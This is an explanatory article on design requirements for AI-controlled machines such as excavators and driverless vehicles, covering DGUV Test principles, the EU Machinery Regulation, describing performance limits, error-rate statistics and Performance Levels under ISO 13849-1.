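# Operator-facing design requirements for AI-controlled machines

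## The six requirements and where they come from

Operator-facing design requirements for AI-controlled machines are rules about what the people who work with these machines must be able to know, see and do. They cover the description that comes with the machine, the signals it gives while running, its behaviour when something breaks, and the controls with which a person can take over or stop it. Most of the machines are familiar types with an AI component added, such as an excavator that brakes when a camera system recognises a person behind it, a saw that stops when it detects a hand, or a farm vehicle without a driver. The AI component is the part of the control system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The operator is the person who works with, supervises or drives the machine. The manufacturer is whoever builds the machine, or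 has it built, and either markets it under their own name or puts it into service for their own use.

DGUV Test's *General Principles for Assessing the Safety of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), a five-page paper also known as DGUV Test Information 05, lists six such requirements. The DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, is the umbrella association of the country's statutory accident insurers, and employers and employees are equally represented in its governing bodies. According to the DGUV's *Working for the German Social Accident Insurance*, these insurers cover about 65 million people in around four million companies. They pay for rehabilitation and compensation after accidents at work, so they have a direct interest in preventing them. Testing machines is part of that prevention work, and the 13 testing and certification bodies that do it form the DGUV Test network, which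 published *Around 100 Years Testing and Certification*.

The 2021 paper guides people who write test requirements for particular products. It is not law, and it does not cover ethics or liability. Two test documents from February 2026 are more specific. DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing and certification of safety-related assistance systems* (2026), or GS-BAU-70, names the 2021 paper as a possible basis for the AI part of a test. DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026), or GS-BAU-71, covers a single kind of product. It requires the supplied documentation to state the operating limits clearly, and it requires a clear indication to the operator when person detection has stopped working. The 2021 list contains more general versions of both requirements. The two test documents bind a manufacturer only through a contract with the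 testing body.

### Principle 8 and its six duties

The list belongs to Principle 8 of ten, under the heading that AI technologies "shall not suggest a level of safety that does not exist". The German original, DGUV Test's *Allgemeine Grundsätze für die sicherheitstechnische Bewertung von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI)* (2021), is blunter. Its verb is *vortäuschen*, to feign. Six duties follow:

1. The manufacturer describes the functions and the performance limits of the system unambiguously.
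2. The safety level of hardware and software rises with the level of automation and with the risk.
3. The operator can see the functional status of the system.
4. The system monitors itself and diagnoses faults, and it enters a safe state where a fault is critical enough.
5. The human-machine interface meets ergonomic requirements.
6. Humans can override the system or shut it down.

Performance limits are the conditions under which the system works as described and how often it fails under those conditions. Functional status is what the system is currently doing and able to do: its mode, readiness, and any loss of capability or fault. A fault is a defect in hardware, software or communication that can make the system fail. A safe state is one in which the machine poses an acceptable risk to people, which may or may not require it to stand still.

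A manufacturer can avoid feigned safety by correcting the impression the machine gives or by raising the protection to match it. The requirements for description, status display and interface mostly correct the impression, while those for the safety level, the response to faults and the override add protection. DGUV Test does not group the requirements this way, but the grouping explains why a list about false appearances includes requirements for hardware.

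Principle 8 also covers informing operators of the safety limits during use, for example when their own behaviour brings them close to one. The English version requires this ("shall"), while the German version only recommends it (*sollten*, "should"). Both versions require the manufacturer to make the limits known.

Most of the other principles concern the inside of the system and its life after sale. They forbid systems that keep learning in operation from having a dangerous effect on safety functions, they require whatever takes the safety decisions to be safe itself and to follow functional safety standards, and they call for sound data, records of decisions, protection against manipulation and observation of the product in the field. (Functional safety is the reliable working of protective controls, even when a fault occurs.)

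### Assistance systems and safety functions

Under Principle 2, an AI-based assistance system supports people but cannot count as a safety function. A safety function reduces a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. The manufacturer relies on safety functions when judging in the risk assessment whether the machine is safe enough, but the machine must be safe enough without an assistance system. According to *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz* (Beckers, 2025), assistance functions make no formal contribution to the required risk reduction, so a manufacturer may only add them to safeguards that are already there.

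However, operators do not consult the risk assessment. *Die Sicherheit hängt davon ab, wie künstliche Intelligenz gestaltet ist* (Haase and Steimers, 2021), an interview with two members of DGUV Test's AI project group, gives the example of a truck with a rear camera and a monitor. An AI component searches the picture for people and sounds a tone when it finds one. The tone gives a driver who keeps looking one more chance to notice somebody. But a driver who relies on the tone looks less, and the detection sometimes fails. When it does, this driver is worse off than a driver with no system at all, who would have checked.

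The AI component can miss a person even when the truck's camera and computer are running exactly as designed. A wrong output from a system with no broken parts is called a performance insufficiency, and checking only for defective parts will not reveal it.

A detector's benefit can vanish if the driver comes to rely on it. As an invented example, suppose that an attentive driver overlooks one person in 100 and the detector misses one in 20. If their errors are independent, both miss the same person once in 2,000 cases. If the driver stops looking and waits for the tone, the figure rises to one in 20, five times worse than the attentive driver alone. Let *d* be the share of people the driver misses without the system, *s* the share the detector misses, and *d′* the share the driver misses after getting used to the system. The system helps as long as *s* × *d′* is smaller than *d*. In this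 example, the benefit is gone once the driver overlooks one person in five. Assuming independence is also likely to overstate the benefit, because darkness and dirt hamper both eyes and cameras.

How far real operators slip towards that point has to be measured, and the interview provides only an example. Some figures come from cars, which fall under different law. Christopher Frank, writing in DGUV Forum's *Digitalisierung und KI im Arbeitsschutz* (2026), cites a study that found a 12 per cent higher accident risk with ordinary cruise control and a 1.8 per cent higher risk with the adaptive kind. Neither kind of cruise control is a warning system, and the drivers with adaptive cruise control had set speeds well above the legal limit. The study therefore supports the broader claim that people may drive differently when a machine helps them, but provides little evidence about whether they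 stop looking.

The objection is to relying on an assistance system as if it were a safeguard, not to using one at all. Haase also describes a saw that stops when an AI component detects a hand, and expects such saws to reduce accidents markedly even though the protection is incomplete.

The 2026 edition of DGUV Test's GS-BAU-70 sorts what it calls assistance systems into five classes, and the classes show where the line runs.

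| Class | What the system does | Example | Part of the risk reduction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Informs | Camera image of the surroundings | No |
| B | Warns | Warning when it recognises a person | No |
| C | Intervenes; the user can override it | Braking to a standstill for a person; hand detection on a saw | No |
| D | Intervenes, and may take over part of the task; the user can override it | Automated driving and loading functions; the class C examples, if the manufacturer counts on them | Yes |
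| E | Runs fully automatically; the user cannot override it | Driverless driving and loading | Outside the document's scope |

The same automatic brake can fall into class C or class D, depending on its role in the manufacturer's risk reduction. In classes A to C, the user keeps full responsibility and the system needs no Performance Level (PL), the grade from a to e that the standard ISO 13849-1 uses to rate how reliably a safety function works. A class D system performs a safety function, whatever it is called, so it must meet the requirements for functional safety in full. Only classes A to C count as "assistance systems" in the stricter sense of Principle 2.

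A manufacturer could not rely on a person-detection system to protect people just because it passed the test in DGUV Test's GS-BAU-71. In that test, a person stands in at least 20 positions around a stationary machine, with and without a high-visibility vest and helmet, and the system must detect the person and warn every time. This is a demanding standard for a system that only assists the operator, but even 100 independent trials without a miss would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true miss rate of about 3 per cent. The procedure also excludes heavy rain, dust, fog and smoke.

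### The order of protective measures

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, ranks the ways of dealing with a machine's hazards. It applies directly in every member state from 20 January 2027. Its Annex III lists the essential health and safety requirements for the design and construction of machines, and numbers such as 1.1.2 refer to sections of that annex. Some requirements, including the ranking, always apply, while the others apply only where the machine presents the corresponding hazard. Road vehicles and aircraft largely fall under other law, but the Regulation covers machines mounted on trucks. In the annex, "operator" includes the people who install, clean and repair a machine.

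Section 1.1.2 requires the manufacturer to reduce risk in a fixed order. The manufacturer must first design the machine to eliminate the hazard or, where that is impossible, to make the risk as small as possible. For risks that design cannot eliminate, the manufacturer must then add safeguards, which are either guards (physical barriers) or protective devices (which reduce the risk by other means). Finally, the manufacturer must inform users of the risks that remain and of any need for training or personal protective equipment. For example, the design of a mobile machine that reverses among people might give the driver a direct view to the rear and limit the reversing speed. A safeguard would stop the machine when someone stands behind it. The warning tone and the page in the manual count as information.

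A warning cannot replace a safeguard because it leaves the hazard in place. The machine keeps moving, and whether anyone gets hurt depends on someone hearing the warning, understanding it and reacting in time. A working safeguard acts on the machine itself, whether or not the operator is paying attention.

Safeguards and warnings also fail in different ways. Section 1.4.3 requires that moving parts stop or cannot start if a component of a protective device is missing or fails, so the driver notices a failed safeguard because the machine will not run. If a warning tone fails, the driver hears nothing, just as when nobody is there. Self-diagnosis can detect a broken loudspeaker, but if the AI component never recognises a person, the tone stays silent even though every part is working. For these reasons, section 1.7.2 provides for warnings where risks remain despite the design and the safeguards,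 and a manufacturer who could have fitted a safeguard cannot fit a buzzer instead to save money.

An AI warning keeps the same rank in this order even if its recognition improves. Connecting the same AI component to the brakes changes its function, but the manufacturer may count it as a safeguard only after showing that it meets the requirements for safeguards.

### Why conventional technology comes first

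That proof was the obstacle in 2021 and is one reason for Principle 1: if conventional technology can do a task, the manufacturer should prefer it to AI. In the interview with Haase and Steimers, Steimers gives the practical reason that AI was fashionable and made research funding easier to obtain, so some projects were likely to use it without needing it. DGUV Test adds the engineering reason. Conventional safety functions often have two channels, so if one develops a fault, the other still provides the protection, and fault detection brings the machine to a safe state. Engineers can analyse such a circuit part by part. A deep neural network is usually too complex for that, so assessors have to test it as a black box, using its inputs and outputs. The functional safety standards of the time, ISO 13849-1, IEC 62061 and IEC 61508, contained no specific requirements for AI.

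According to the paper, Principle 1 holds only for the technology of its day, and later advances may make it necessary to revise the principle or even drop it. The paper gives no test for when to do so. Principle 1 expresses a preference for conventional technology. In Principle 8, the paper concludes from this preference that AI-based systems are no substitute for classical protective devices, which is a stronger claim than the wording of Principle 1 supports.

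Five years later the position had changed little. In the 2026 issue of DGUV Forum, Svenja Granderath of the accident insurer for the wood and metal industries writes that AI can currently support safety functions but not replace them, because standards and regulation are incomplete. Beckers also sees a technical difficulty, since tiny changes in conditions can considerably alter an AI system's decision and no test programme can cover every situation the system will meet. He still expects a proof of safety to become more likely as research and standards develop.

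The standard that would help most, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still in preparation. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page describes the first part of this technical specification, which is to set requirements for using AI within a safety function and for using conventional safety functions to keep an AI system safe. The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a collection of worked applications, closed in April 2026.

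## Describing what the system can and cannot do

Standards for AI in safety functions are still unfinished, so operators depend on the manufacturer's description to know how far they can rely on an AI component. DGUV Test requires an unambiguous description but does not define "unambiguous". In practice, two people who have read the description should agree on whether a given situation lies within the performance limits. They should also be able to test whether the machine does what the manufacturer promises in that situation.

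### From a vague sentence to a testable one

Consider two invented manual entries for an excavator with a rear camera that detects people. Here is the vague one:

> The system reliably detects people behind the machine. Poor visibility may impair detection.

No test could prove this wrong, because the manufacturer can blame any missed person on poor visibility. A driver who is still working at dusk cannot tell from it whether to get out and look. A testable entry is longer:

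> The system warns the driver but does not brake. A tone sounds within 0.3 seconds when a person at least 1.2 m tall stands or walks 1 to 6 m behind the reversing machine. This applies at speeds up to 8 km/h, in at least 50 lux of light and without rain, snow or fog. Under these conditions, software version 4.2 missed none of 3,000 people. It often misses people who kneel or lie down. We have not tested it in snow.

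Anyone can check this with a light meter, a tape measure and help from colleagues. The driver has no light meter, so the manual also needs a rule the driver can apply in the cab, such as not relying on the tone once the work lights are on.

The entry has to name the conditions because they change how often the camera system is wrong. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the National Academies, the US advisory bodies for science, engineering and medicine, reports that distance, low light, rain, fog, snow, smoke and dust can all make the picture ambiguous. The surroundings also matter, but less predictably. Researchers found that one system for telling bears from dogs relied heavily on snow in the background. A person detector that learned from pictures of tidy yards might depend on something equally irrelevant, so the entry should also name the kinds of site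 where the manufacturer tested it.

Machine learning tends to do better on common cases than on rare ones. DGUV Test's Principle 5 therefore recommends that the data for a system that identifies people include people of different heights, shapes, skin colours and facial features. A description for operators should cover those differences too, along with the postures and clothing of the job, since someone may need to kneel behind an excavator to connect a pipe.

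Known failures and gaps in testing need separate entries. The hypothetical system often misses people who kneel, and nobody knows how it performs in snow. A careful driver would treat both cases as if there were no detection at all. Some testing gaps will always remain because, as DGUV Test concedes in Principle 10, nobody can fully specify the use and environment of an AI system in advance, partly because people look so different. The manufacturer can still list what it tested and promise nothing beyond that.

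The entry should include the software version because a retrained AI component can make different mistakes, in which case the earlier trials no longer support the old figure. *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, a policy paper from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, recommends new training for operators with every update.

### How a limit gets its number

Some limits depend on stopping distance. Suppose the camera system detects people dependably up to 6 metres away. The warning tone sounds after 0.3 seconds, the driver takes another 1.5 seconds to brake, and the brakes then slow the machine by 2 metres per second every second. At 8 km/h the machine travels 4.0 metres before braking and 1.2 metres during it, a total of 5.2 metres. At 10 km/h it needs 6.9 metres to stop, so it would hit a person first detected at 6 metres. The manufacturer can therefore promise a useful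 warning at 8 km/h but not at 10 km/h.

An error rate has to come from trials, and a run without any errors does not show that the rate is zero. Let *p* be the true share of people the system misses. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no miss in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The usual convention is to reject every value of *p* that would produce a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value left satisfies

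(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system has no misses in *n* independent trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 trials, the bound is about 0.1 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, but these trials cannot show it. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.16 per cent for 3,000 trials.

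Whether 0.1 per cent is good enough depends on how often people walk behind the machine. If they do so 40 times a day on 200 working days a year, that makes 8,000 encounters, and a miss rate of 0.1 per cent would mean eight missed people a year. (Standards for safety functions count dangerous failures per hour instead, so a comparison also requires the number of encounters per hour.)

The bound has to be worked out separately for each condition. Test results for the invented excavator might look like this:

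| Condition | Trials | Misses | Observed miss rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, dry | 3,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.1% |
| Dusk (10 to 50 lux), dry | 600 | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |
| Daylight, moderate rain | 300 | 6 | 2% | 3.9% |
| Snow | 0 | – | – | Unknown |

A manufacturer can promise a miss rate of at most 0.1 per cent only in dry daylight. The system made no mistakes at dusk, but 600 trials are too few to support that promise. Another 2,400 dusk trials without a miss would be enough to include dusk. If the manufacturer pooled all 3,900 trials instead, it could truthfully advertise a detection rate of 99.8 per cent, but a driver working in the rain would not know that the system missed one person in 50 in those conditions.

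Outside testers sometimes measure how a system performs in a single condition. The American Automobile Association's *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025) reported that systems that steer and control a car's speed had trouble every nine minutes on average in heavy traffic. That figure gives a driver a better idea of how closely to watch than a general reminder to stay alert, though it does not apply to an open motorway.

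### When clean trials prove little

The rule of three assumes independent trials. A camera that takes 25 pictures a second produces 3,000 pictures of one person crossing a yard in two minutes. If the system recognises the person in one picture, it will very probably do so in the next, so the 3,000 pictures are closer to one independent trial than to 3,000. Varying the person, the place and the light between trials makes the trials more independent.

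The trials must also resemble the work. Suppose all 3,000 people in the test stood upright, but on a real site one in 20 people behind the machine is kneeling, and the system misses half of those. It then misses at least 2.5 per cent of the people behind the machine, 25 times the 0.1 per cent bound the test seemed to support. More trials of the same kind would widen this gap. After 30,000 trials with upright people and no misses, the bound would fall to 0.01 per cent, but the system would still miss half of the people who kneel.

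The National Academies describe the same problem in medicine. An imaging system trained on data from a university hospital makes more errors at a hospital with a different mix of patients, because cases that were rare in training are common there. A manufacturer that tests its machines with its own staff on its own proving ground should expect a similar rise in errors when demolition firms use them.

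If engineers retrain the system on the people it missed in a test and then repeat that test, a clean result shows mainly that they fixed those cases. The National Academies recommend that a separate team gather the data for checking the system, which helps with this problem and with blind spots in the developers' understanding of the job. But nobody can check before sale whether the unfamiliar things in the test data are typical of those the machine will encounter later.

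### What the instructions and the brochure must contain

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer's instructions to describe the intended use, warn against misuse known from experience, and inform users about residual risks, which remain after design and safeguards (Annex III, section 1.7.4). The instructions must also explain the protective measures users need to take and, if necessary, how to train operators. For mobile machines that travel and work without a driver's constant involvement, section 3.6.3.3 adds the characteristics of the intended travel, working areas and danger zones. The warnings required by section 1.7.2 include warning devices, so a paragraph in the manual may not be enough.

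These clauses do not specify how precisely the manufacturer must describe an AI component's errors. The rules on noise are much stricter. A manufacturer that states a sound level must also state its uncertainty, the operating conditions during the measurement and the measuring method. A miss rate needs nearly the same information, but section 1.7.4 has no matching clause for detection errors. The buyer of an excavator can therefore learn how loud it is, with the margin of error, but may not learn how often its camera system overlooks a person. Manufacturers could use the format of the noise clause to report detection errors.

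The Regulation requires manufacturers to account for reasonably foreseeable misuse, including whatever follows from readily predictable human behaviour. This largely prevents them from avoiding responsibility by stating narrow limits, even though the Regulation defines "intended use" as use in accordance with the instructions. A manufacturer whose instructions restrict an excavator's detector to dry daylight would still have to account for its use in the rain, because it knows that excavators work in the rain.

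Under section 1.7.1.1, the information needed to control the machine must be unambiguous and easily understood, and must not overload the operator. A full table of trials is too much for a driver in the cab. A short card would serve the driver better, and the table could go in the manual for the safety engineer who decides whether the machine suits the site.

Section 1.7.5 extends the duty to sales literature, which may not contradict the instructions on health and safety. A manufacturer breaks this rule if the manual restricts a detector to daylight in dry weather but the brochure promises protection day and night, even when the manual is correct.

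### Whether users learn the limits

A precise description does little to help an operator who never reads it or who is misled by the product's name. Most of the evidence on this is about cars.

Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, analysed a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 drivers about five systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Each respondent heard two of the five names, chosen at random, and judged which activities would be safe with the system switched on. For every activity, drivers were most likely to call it safe when the name was "Autopilot". According to InsideEVs' *IIHS*, a news report on the survey, 48 per cent thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, against 33 per cent for ProPilot Assist and 27 per cent for Super Cruise. Yet Super Cruise was the system that let drivers take their hands off under the right conditions, as Digital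 Trends pointed out.

Tesla, which makes Autopilot, objected that the survey did not represent Tesla owners or people with experience of the system. The objection is partly fair, since few respondents had driven a car with any such system. Interviewers did not mention manufacturers, but many respondents may have known that Tesla makes Autopilot, so the company's reputation could explain part of the effect. The system names were chosen at random, however, so differences between the people asked about each system are unlikely to explain the results. The survey is good evidence of what people expect before they drive, but weaker evidence of what owners do.

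The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers, later surveyed people who regularly used Autopilot, Super Cruise or ProPILOT Assist. These drivers were more likely to eat or text with the system on than when driving unassisted, according to Reuters' *Many U.S. drivers treat partially automated cars as self-driving* (2022). Some may have known the limits and ignored them, in which case a better manual would not have helped.

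Clear wording in the manual was evidently not enough. Insurance Journal (2019) quoted IIHS president David Harkey as saying that Tesla's manual clearly described Autopilot's steering as a hands-on feature, but that the message had not reached everybody. Drivers also misunderstand other brands' systems and those with plainer names. In an older survey of car owners, summarised in Safety+Health's *AAA*, nearly 80 per cent of those with blind-spot monitoring did not know its limitations or wrongly believed that it could accurately detect pedestrians, cyclists or fast-passing vehicles. A third of those with automatic emergency braking did not realise that ice, snow or dirt could block its sensors.

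Newer figures suggest that people also misjudge how much they have learned. *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Mason, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,466 drivers online. Buyers of new cars rated their understanding of adaptive cruise control and lane centring higher than buyers of used cars did, but the two groups did not differ in measured understanding, which was only moderate. Almost three-quarters of buyers had tried to learn about their cruise control, mostly by driving with it or consulting the manual. The respondents were volunteers from a crowdsourcing platform, so the percentages may not hold for drivers in general, but the sample is less likely to explain the mismatch between confidence and knowledge.

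Machine operators often work with whatever their employer has bought or hired, so they are probably more like people who rent or borrow a car than people who buy one. Most of the renters and borrowers whom Mason and colleagues surveyed had not read about the two systems in the manual, and few had heard about them from whoever provided the car. Respondents were also less interested in learning about such systems for a work vehicle than when buying a car. Employers can require instruction before anyone uses a machine, which rental firms rarely do. But manufacturers should not assume that the operator has seen the manual. Mason and colleagues recommend short guides for cars, and these would suit excavators too.

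### The California case on "Autopilot"

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has treated product names as part of how a system's abilities are described. In November 2023 it brought a case against Tesla over the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and a sentence on Tesla's website about trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves at the time and still cannot, according to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). An administrative law judge concluded that the terms were misleading and broke state law. According to Daily Dot, the judge said a reasonable consumer would probably believe that a car with Full Self-Driving Capability did not need a driver's "constant, undivided attention".

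The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the judge's findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would take effect. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". By 17 February 2026 it had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and so avoided the suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

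Tesla nevertheless sued to overturn the finding. It argued in its court filing of 13 February, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026), that nobody could buy or use either feature without seeing clear and repeated statements that the car was not autonomous. No ruling on this suit had been reported by early December 2026. In October, a federal appeals court ended a separate class action by buyers because nothing proved that all of them had seen the same allegedly false statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. That decision did not settle whether the features' names are misleading.

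The surveys give reason to doubt Tesla's defence that accurate small print corrects a bold name, since many people remember the name and not the small print. Section 1.7.5 would make this defence even harder for machinery in Europe. Clear instructions would not excuse a brochure that contradicts them, because an authority would compare the brochure against those instructions. It is less certain that a name alone can count as a contradiction, as the clause mentions only sales literature. A manufacturer can avoid the question by naming the system after its function, for example "rear person warning" instead of "guardian".

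### Indicating a limit as the operator approaches it

DGUV Test wants operators to get a signal, wherever possible, as they near a limit. This signal reaches people who never opened the manual, and it comes when they need it. Unlike a display of the current mode, it concerns what is about to change.

To warn the operator before it reaches a limit, the machine has to measure the relevant quantity, compare it with the limit, and signal early enough for the operator to respond. This is straightforward for speed and position. A machine travelling at 8 km/h covers about 11 metres in five seconds, so to give the driver five seconds to react, it has to signal at least that far before the edge of the permitted area.

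Other limits are much harder to measure. A camera system can estimate how dark it is, but it cannot warn that it is about to miss a kneeling person, because it would first have to detect that person. The National Academies suggest a separate detector that checks whether the system is still within its operating conditions. Engineers train the detector on examples from outside those conditions, such as fog or snow, covering as many kinds as they can think of. The detector also makes errors, and its designers must balance the risk of missing unsuitable conditions against the risk of false alarms.

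The HFES policy paper recommends telling users throughout operation, not only when the system reaches its limits, how well it can handle current and upcoming situations and how reliable its sensor data are, because users often do not know when a system can no longer handle a situation. It cites studies in which such information markedly reduced poor outcomes. Current cars fall short even on a simpler signal, the alert that an assistance feature has switched itself off. After its traffic-jam tests, AAA urged manufacturers to make these alerts more obvious.

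### Describing a limit or enforcing it

A machine can also enforce its own limits, so that the operator does not have to remember them. For example, a driverless loader might stop at the edge of its mapped area, or an excavator might cap its reversing speed at 8 km/h while the camera system is on.

The Machinery Regulation tends to favour enforcing a machine's limits through design over stating them in instructions. It ranks information last among protective measures, and section 1.1.2 also requires the manufacturer to design the machine to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk. For machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and varying levels of autonomy, section 1.2.1 requires control systems that keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. A manual that forbids driving beyond the map would not satisfy that requirement if the machine could still do so.

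A machine can enforce a limit only as reliably as it can recognise it. Suppose a machine spends 1 per cent of its time in fog too thick for its cameras, and its fog detector detects the fog for 95 per cent of that time but raises a false alarm during 2 per cent of the rest. In 10,000 minutes, about a month of work, the machine correctly stops for 95 minutes, keeps working in fog for 5 and stops unnecessarily for 198. False alarms therefore cause about two-thirds of the downtime, and operators who lose more than three hours a month to them have a strong motive to bypass the detector. A less sensitive setting would reduce the false alarms but leave the machine working in fog for longer.

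Position is easier to check, because the machine can often determine it without the AI component that looks for people. But being inside a mapped area confirms only where the machine is. Someone may have dug a trench since the survey, or a worker may be kneeling in the machine's path.

For an assistance system, enforcement can also mean switching off the assistance rather than stopping the machine. The excavator has to be safe enough without its warning tone, so it does not need to be immobilised in heavy rain. But the machine must make it obvious that detection is off, or the driver may assume that silence means the yard is empty.

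A manufacturer should therefore enforce the limits that the machine can measure reliably, such as speed and location, and also describe them so buyers can judge whether the machine suits their site. Where the machine cannot recognise a limit, as with the kneeling worker, the manufacturer can only describe it. If the risk is still too high with a description in the manual, the machine needs a different safeguard.

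## Matching the safety level to automation and risk

A manufacturer who adds a safeguard has to decide how dependable it must be. DGUV Test's second duty requires the safety level of hardware and software to rise with the level of automation and the risk, but the 2021 paper provides no scale for any of these. The safety level of machine controls is usually rated with the Performance Level in ISO 13849-1. This scale works well for the switches, valves, brakes and conventional programs it was developed for, but it is poorly suited to AI components.

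### From the risk to a required level

Before choosing any parts, the manufacturer uses a decision tree, the risk graph, to find the level that each safety function needs. Hauke, Bömer and colleagues (2025) explain it in *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen*, a guide to the 2023 edition of the standard from the DGUV's research institute. The manufacturer imagines the machine without the safety function and answers three questions:

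- Would an injury be slight and normally heal (S1), or would it be irreversible or fatal (S2)? As a rule of thumb, more than two days off work means S2.
- Are people in the danger zone rarely and briefly (F1), or often or for long periods (F2)? Entering more than once every 15 minutes means F2, and so does spending more than a twentieth of the operating time there.
- Could someone avoid the harm under certain conditions (P1), or hardly at all (P2)?

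The answers lead to a required level between a, the lowest, and e:

| Injury | Exposure | Avoidance possible (P1) | Avoidance scarcely possible (P2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight (S1) | Rare and short (F1) | a | b |
| Slight (S1) | Frequent or long (F2) | b | c |
| Serious (S2) | Rare and short (F1) | c | d |
| Serious (S2) | Frequent or long (F2) | d | e |

The 2023 edition added a table for judging whether a person can avoid the danger. The manufacturer rates five factors: the user's training, the time to get away, the room to get away, the chance of noticing the danger, and the complexity of the task. If the dangerous part moves faster than 1 metre per second, or reaches the person in less than a second, the time factor gets the worst of three ratings. A worst rating on any factor gives P2. If there are no worst ratings, three or more middle ratings also give P2, two require individual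 judgement, and one or none gives P1.

Suppose the manufacturer of the invented excavator connects the camera system to the brakes and relies on it to protect people. A reversing excavator can kill, so severity is rated S2. If 40 people walk behind it in an eight-hour day, one every 12 minutes, exposure is F2. At 8 km/h the machine moves 2.2 metres per second, so avoidance is rated P2. The braking function therefore needs PL e. If 30 people a day walked behind it, one every 16 minutes, and nobody lingered there, exposure would drop to F1 and the required level to PL d. Slowing the machine down would improve the avoidance rating only if something physical, such as the gearing, limited the speed, because an ordinary speed limit in the control system could itself fail.

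The manufacturer may lower the result by one level if there is evidence that a hazardous event is unlikely, such as a good accident record for comparable machines. But the level must not fall below the one those machines already have, because their safeguards may be the reason for the good record. Hauke and colleagues give the example of a guillotine for cutting stacks of paper. The operator's hands are under the blade in every cycle and there is no time to pull them away, so the graph leads to PL e. Accidents are rare, but existing guillotines already have safeguards at PL e, so the requirement stays at PL e.

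### From the level to a failure rate

Each level corresponds to a range of rates at which the safety function may fail dangerously, meaning it no longer protects people. The last column converts these rates for a single machine running day and night.

| Performance Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure on average every |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
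| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The lower limit for PL e comes from Hauke and colleagues. The version of the table in Certifico's *EN ISO 13849 Sicurezza Sistemi di Comando* (2025) has no such limit, so any rate below 10⁻⁷ would qualify.

Take a conventional safety function with a single channel, which is one chain of parts from the sensor to the brake, without a backup or automatic tests. Its mean time to dangerous failure is 100 years, or 876,000 hours. If the failure rate stays constant over time, it is the reciprocal of that figure:

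1 / 876,000 hours ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

That is PL c. Even with a mean of 100 years to a dangerous failure, the chance of one over a 20-year service life is 1 − e^(−20/100), or about 18 per cent.

More reliable parts would not raise this design above PL c, because the standard normally caps the mean time to dangerous failure for one channel at 100 years. To reach a higher level, the designer has to add automatic tests or a second channel that still works when the first one fails.

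Many safety functions consist of several bought-in parts in series. The manufacturer adds up their failure rates, and the whole chain can never have a higher Performance Level (PL) than its weakest part. Three parts that each have 4 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour qualify for PL d individually, but their combined rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ qualifies only for PL c. A chain that depends on a camera system without a PL has no PL either, regardless of the brakes' PL.

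The failure rate covers only hardware that breaks. For design mistakes, such as programming errors, the standard requires careful development and checking, with stricter measures at higher levels. A manufacturer must meet both kinds of requirement to claim a level.

### Whether automation raises the level

The risk graph has no input for automation, so automation can change the required safety level only through exposure or the chance of avoiding harm, and it does not always increase them.

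A hypothetical tug pulls trolleys through a warehouse at 0.6 metres per second, which earns a middle rating for time. A driver walks alongside and calls out to people, and all the other factors are favourable, so the result is P1. Without the driver, fewer than half of the people in its way notice the quiet tug in time, so the rating for noticing the hazard also drops to the middle. With two middle ratings, the manufacturer must use judgement and may well choose P2. If injuries would be serious and people are often nearby, that choice raises the required level from d to e. For the reversing excavator, removing the driver would make no difference, because its speed alone already leads to P2.

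Automation can also lower the required safety level by reducing how often people are exposed to the hazard. Hauke and colleagues compare a press that a worker loads by hand in every cycle, where exposure is frequent, with a machining centre that someone sets up once a year and then leaves to run. Automating a vehicle that shares its route with pedestrians does not reduce their exposure in this way.

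Automation has a bigger effect on which functions need a Performance Level at all. As long as a driver watches the area behind the excavator, person detection can remain an assistance system with no required level. Without a driver, the machine has to detect people and brake by itself, and this function needs PL e. DGUV Test's rule reflects this change, but a manufacturer who completed the risk graph and then added another level for automation would count the missing driver twice.

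A human supervisor does not always reduce the risk. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), technical report TR 5469 from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, describes an automated car that slows down because of black ice. The driver, who has not noticed the ice, does not understand why the car is slowing down and takes over. The report treats the level of automation as a risk factor because it determines how much the operator knows about the system and how far they can intervene. It distinguishes six levels, from assistance to full autonomy, but does not assign a failure rate to any of them.

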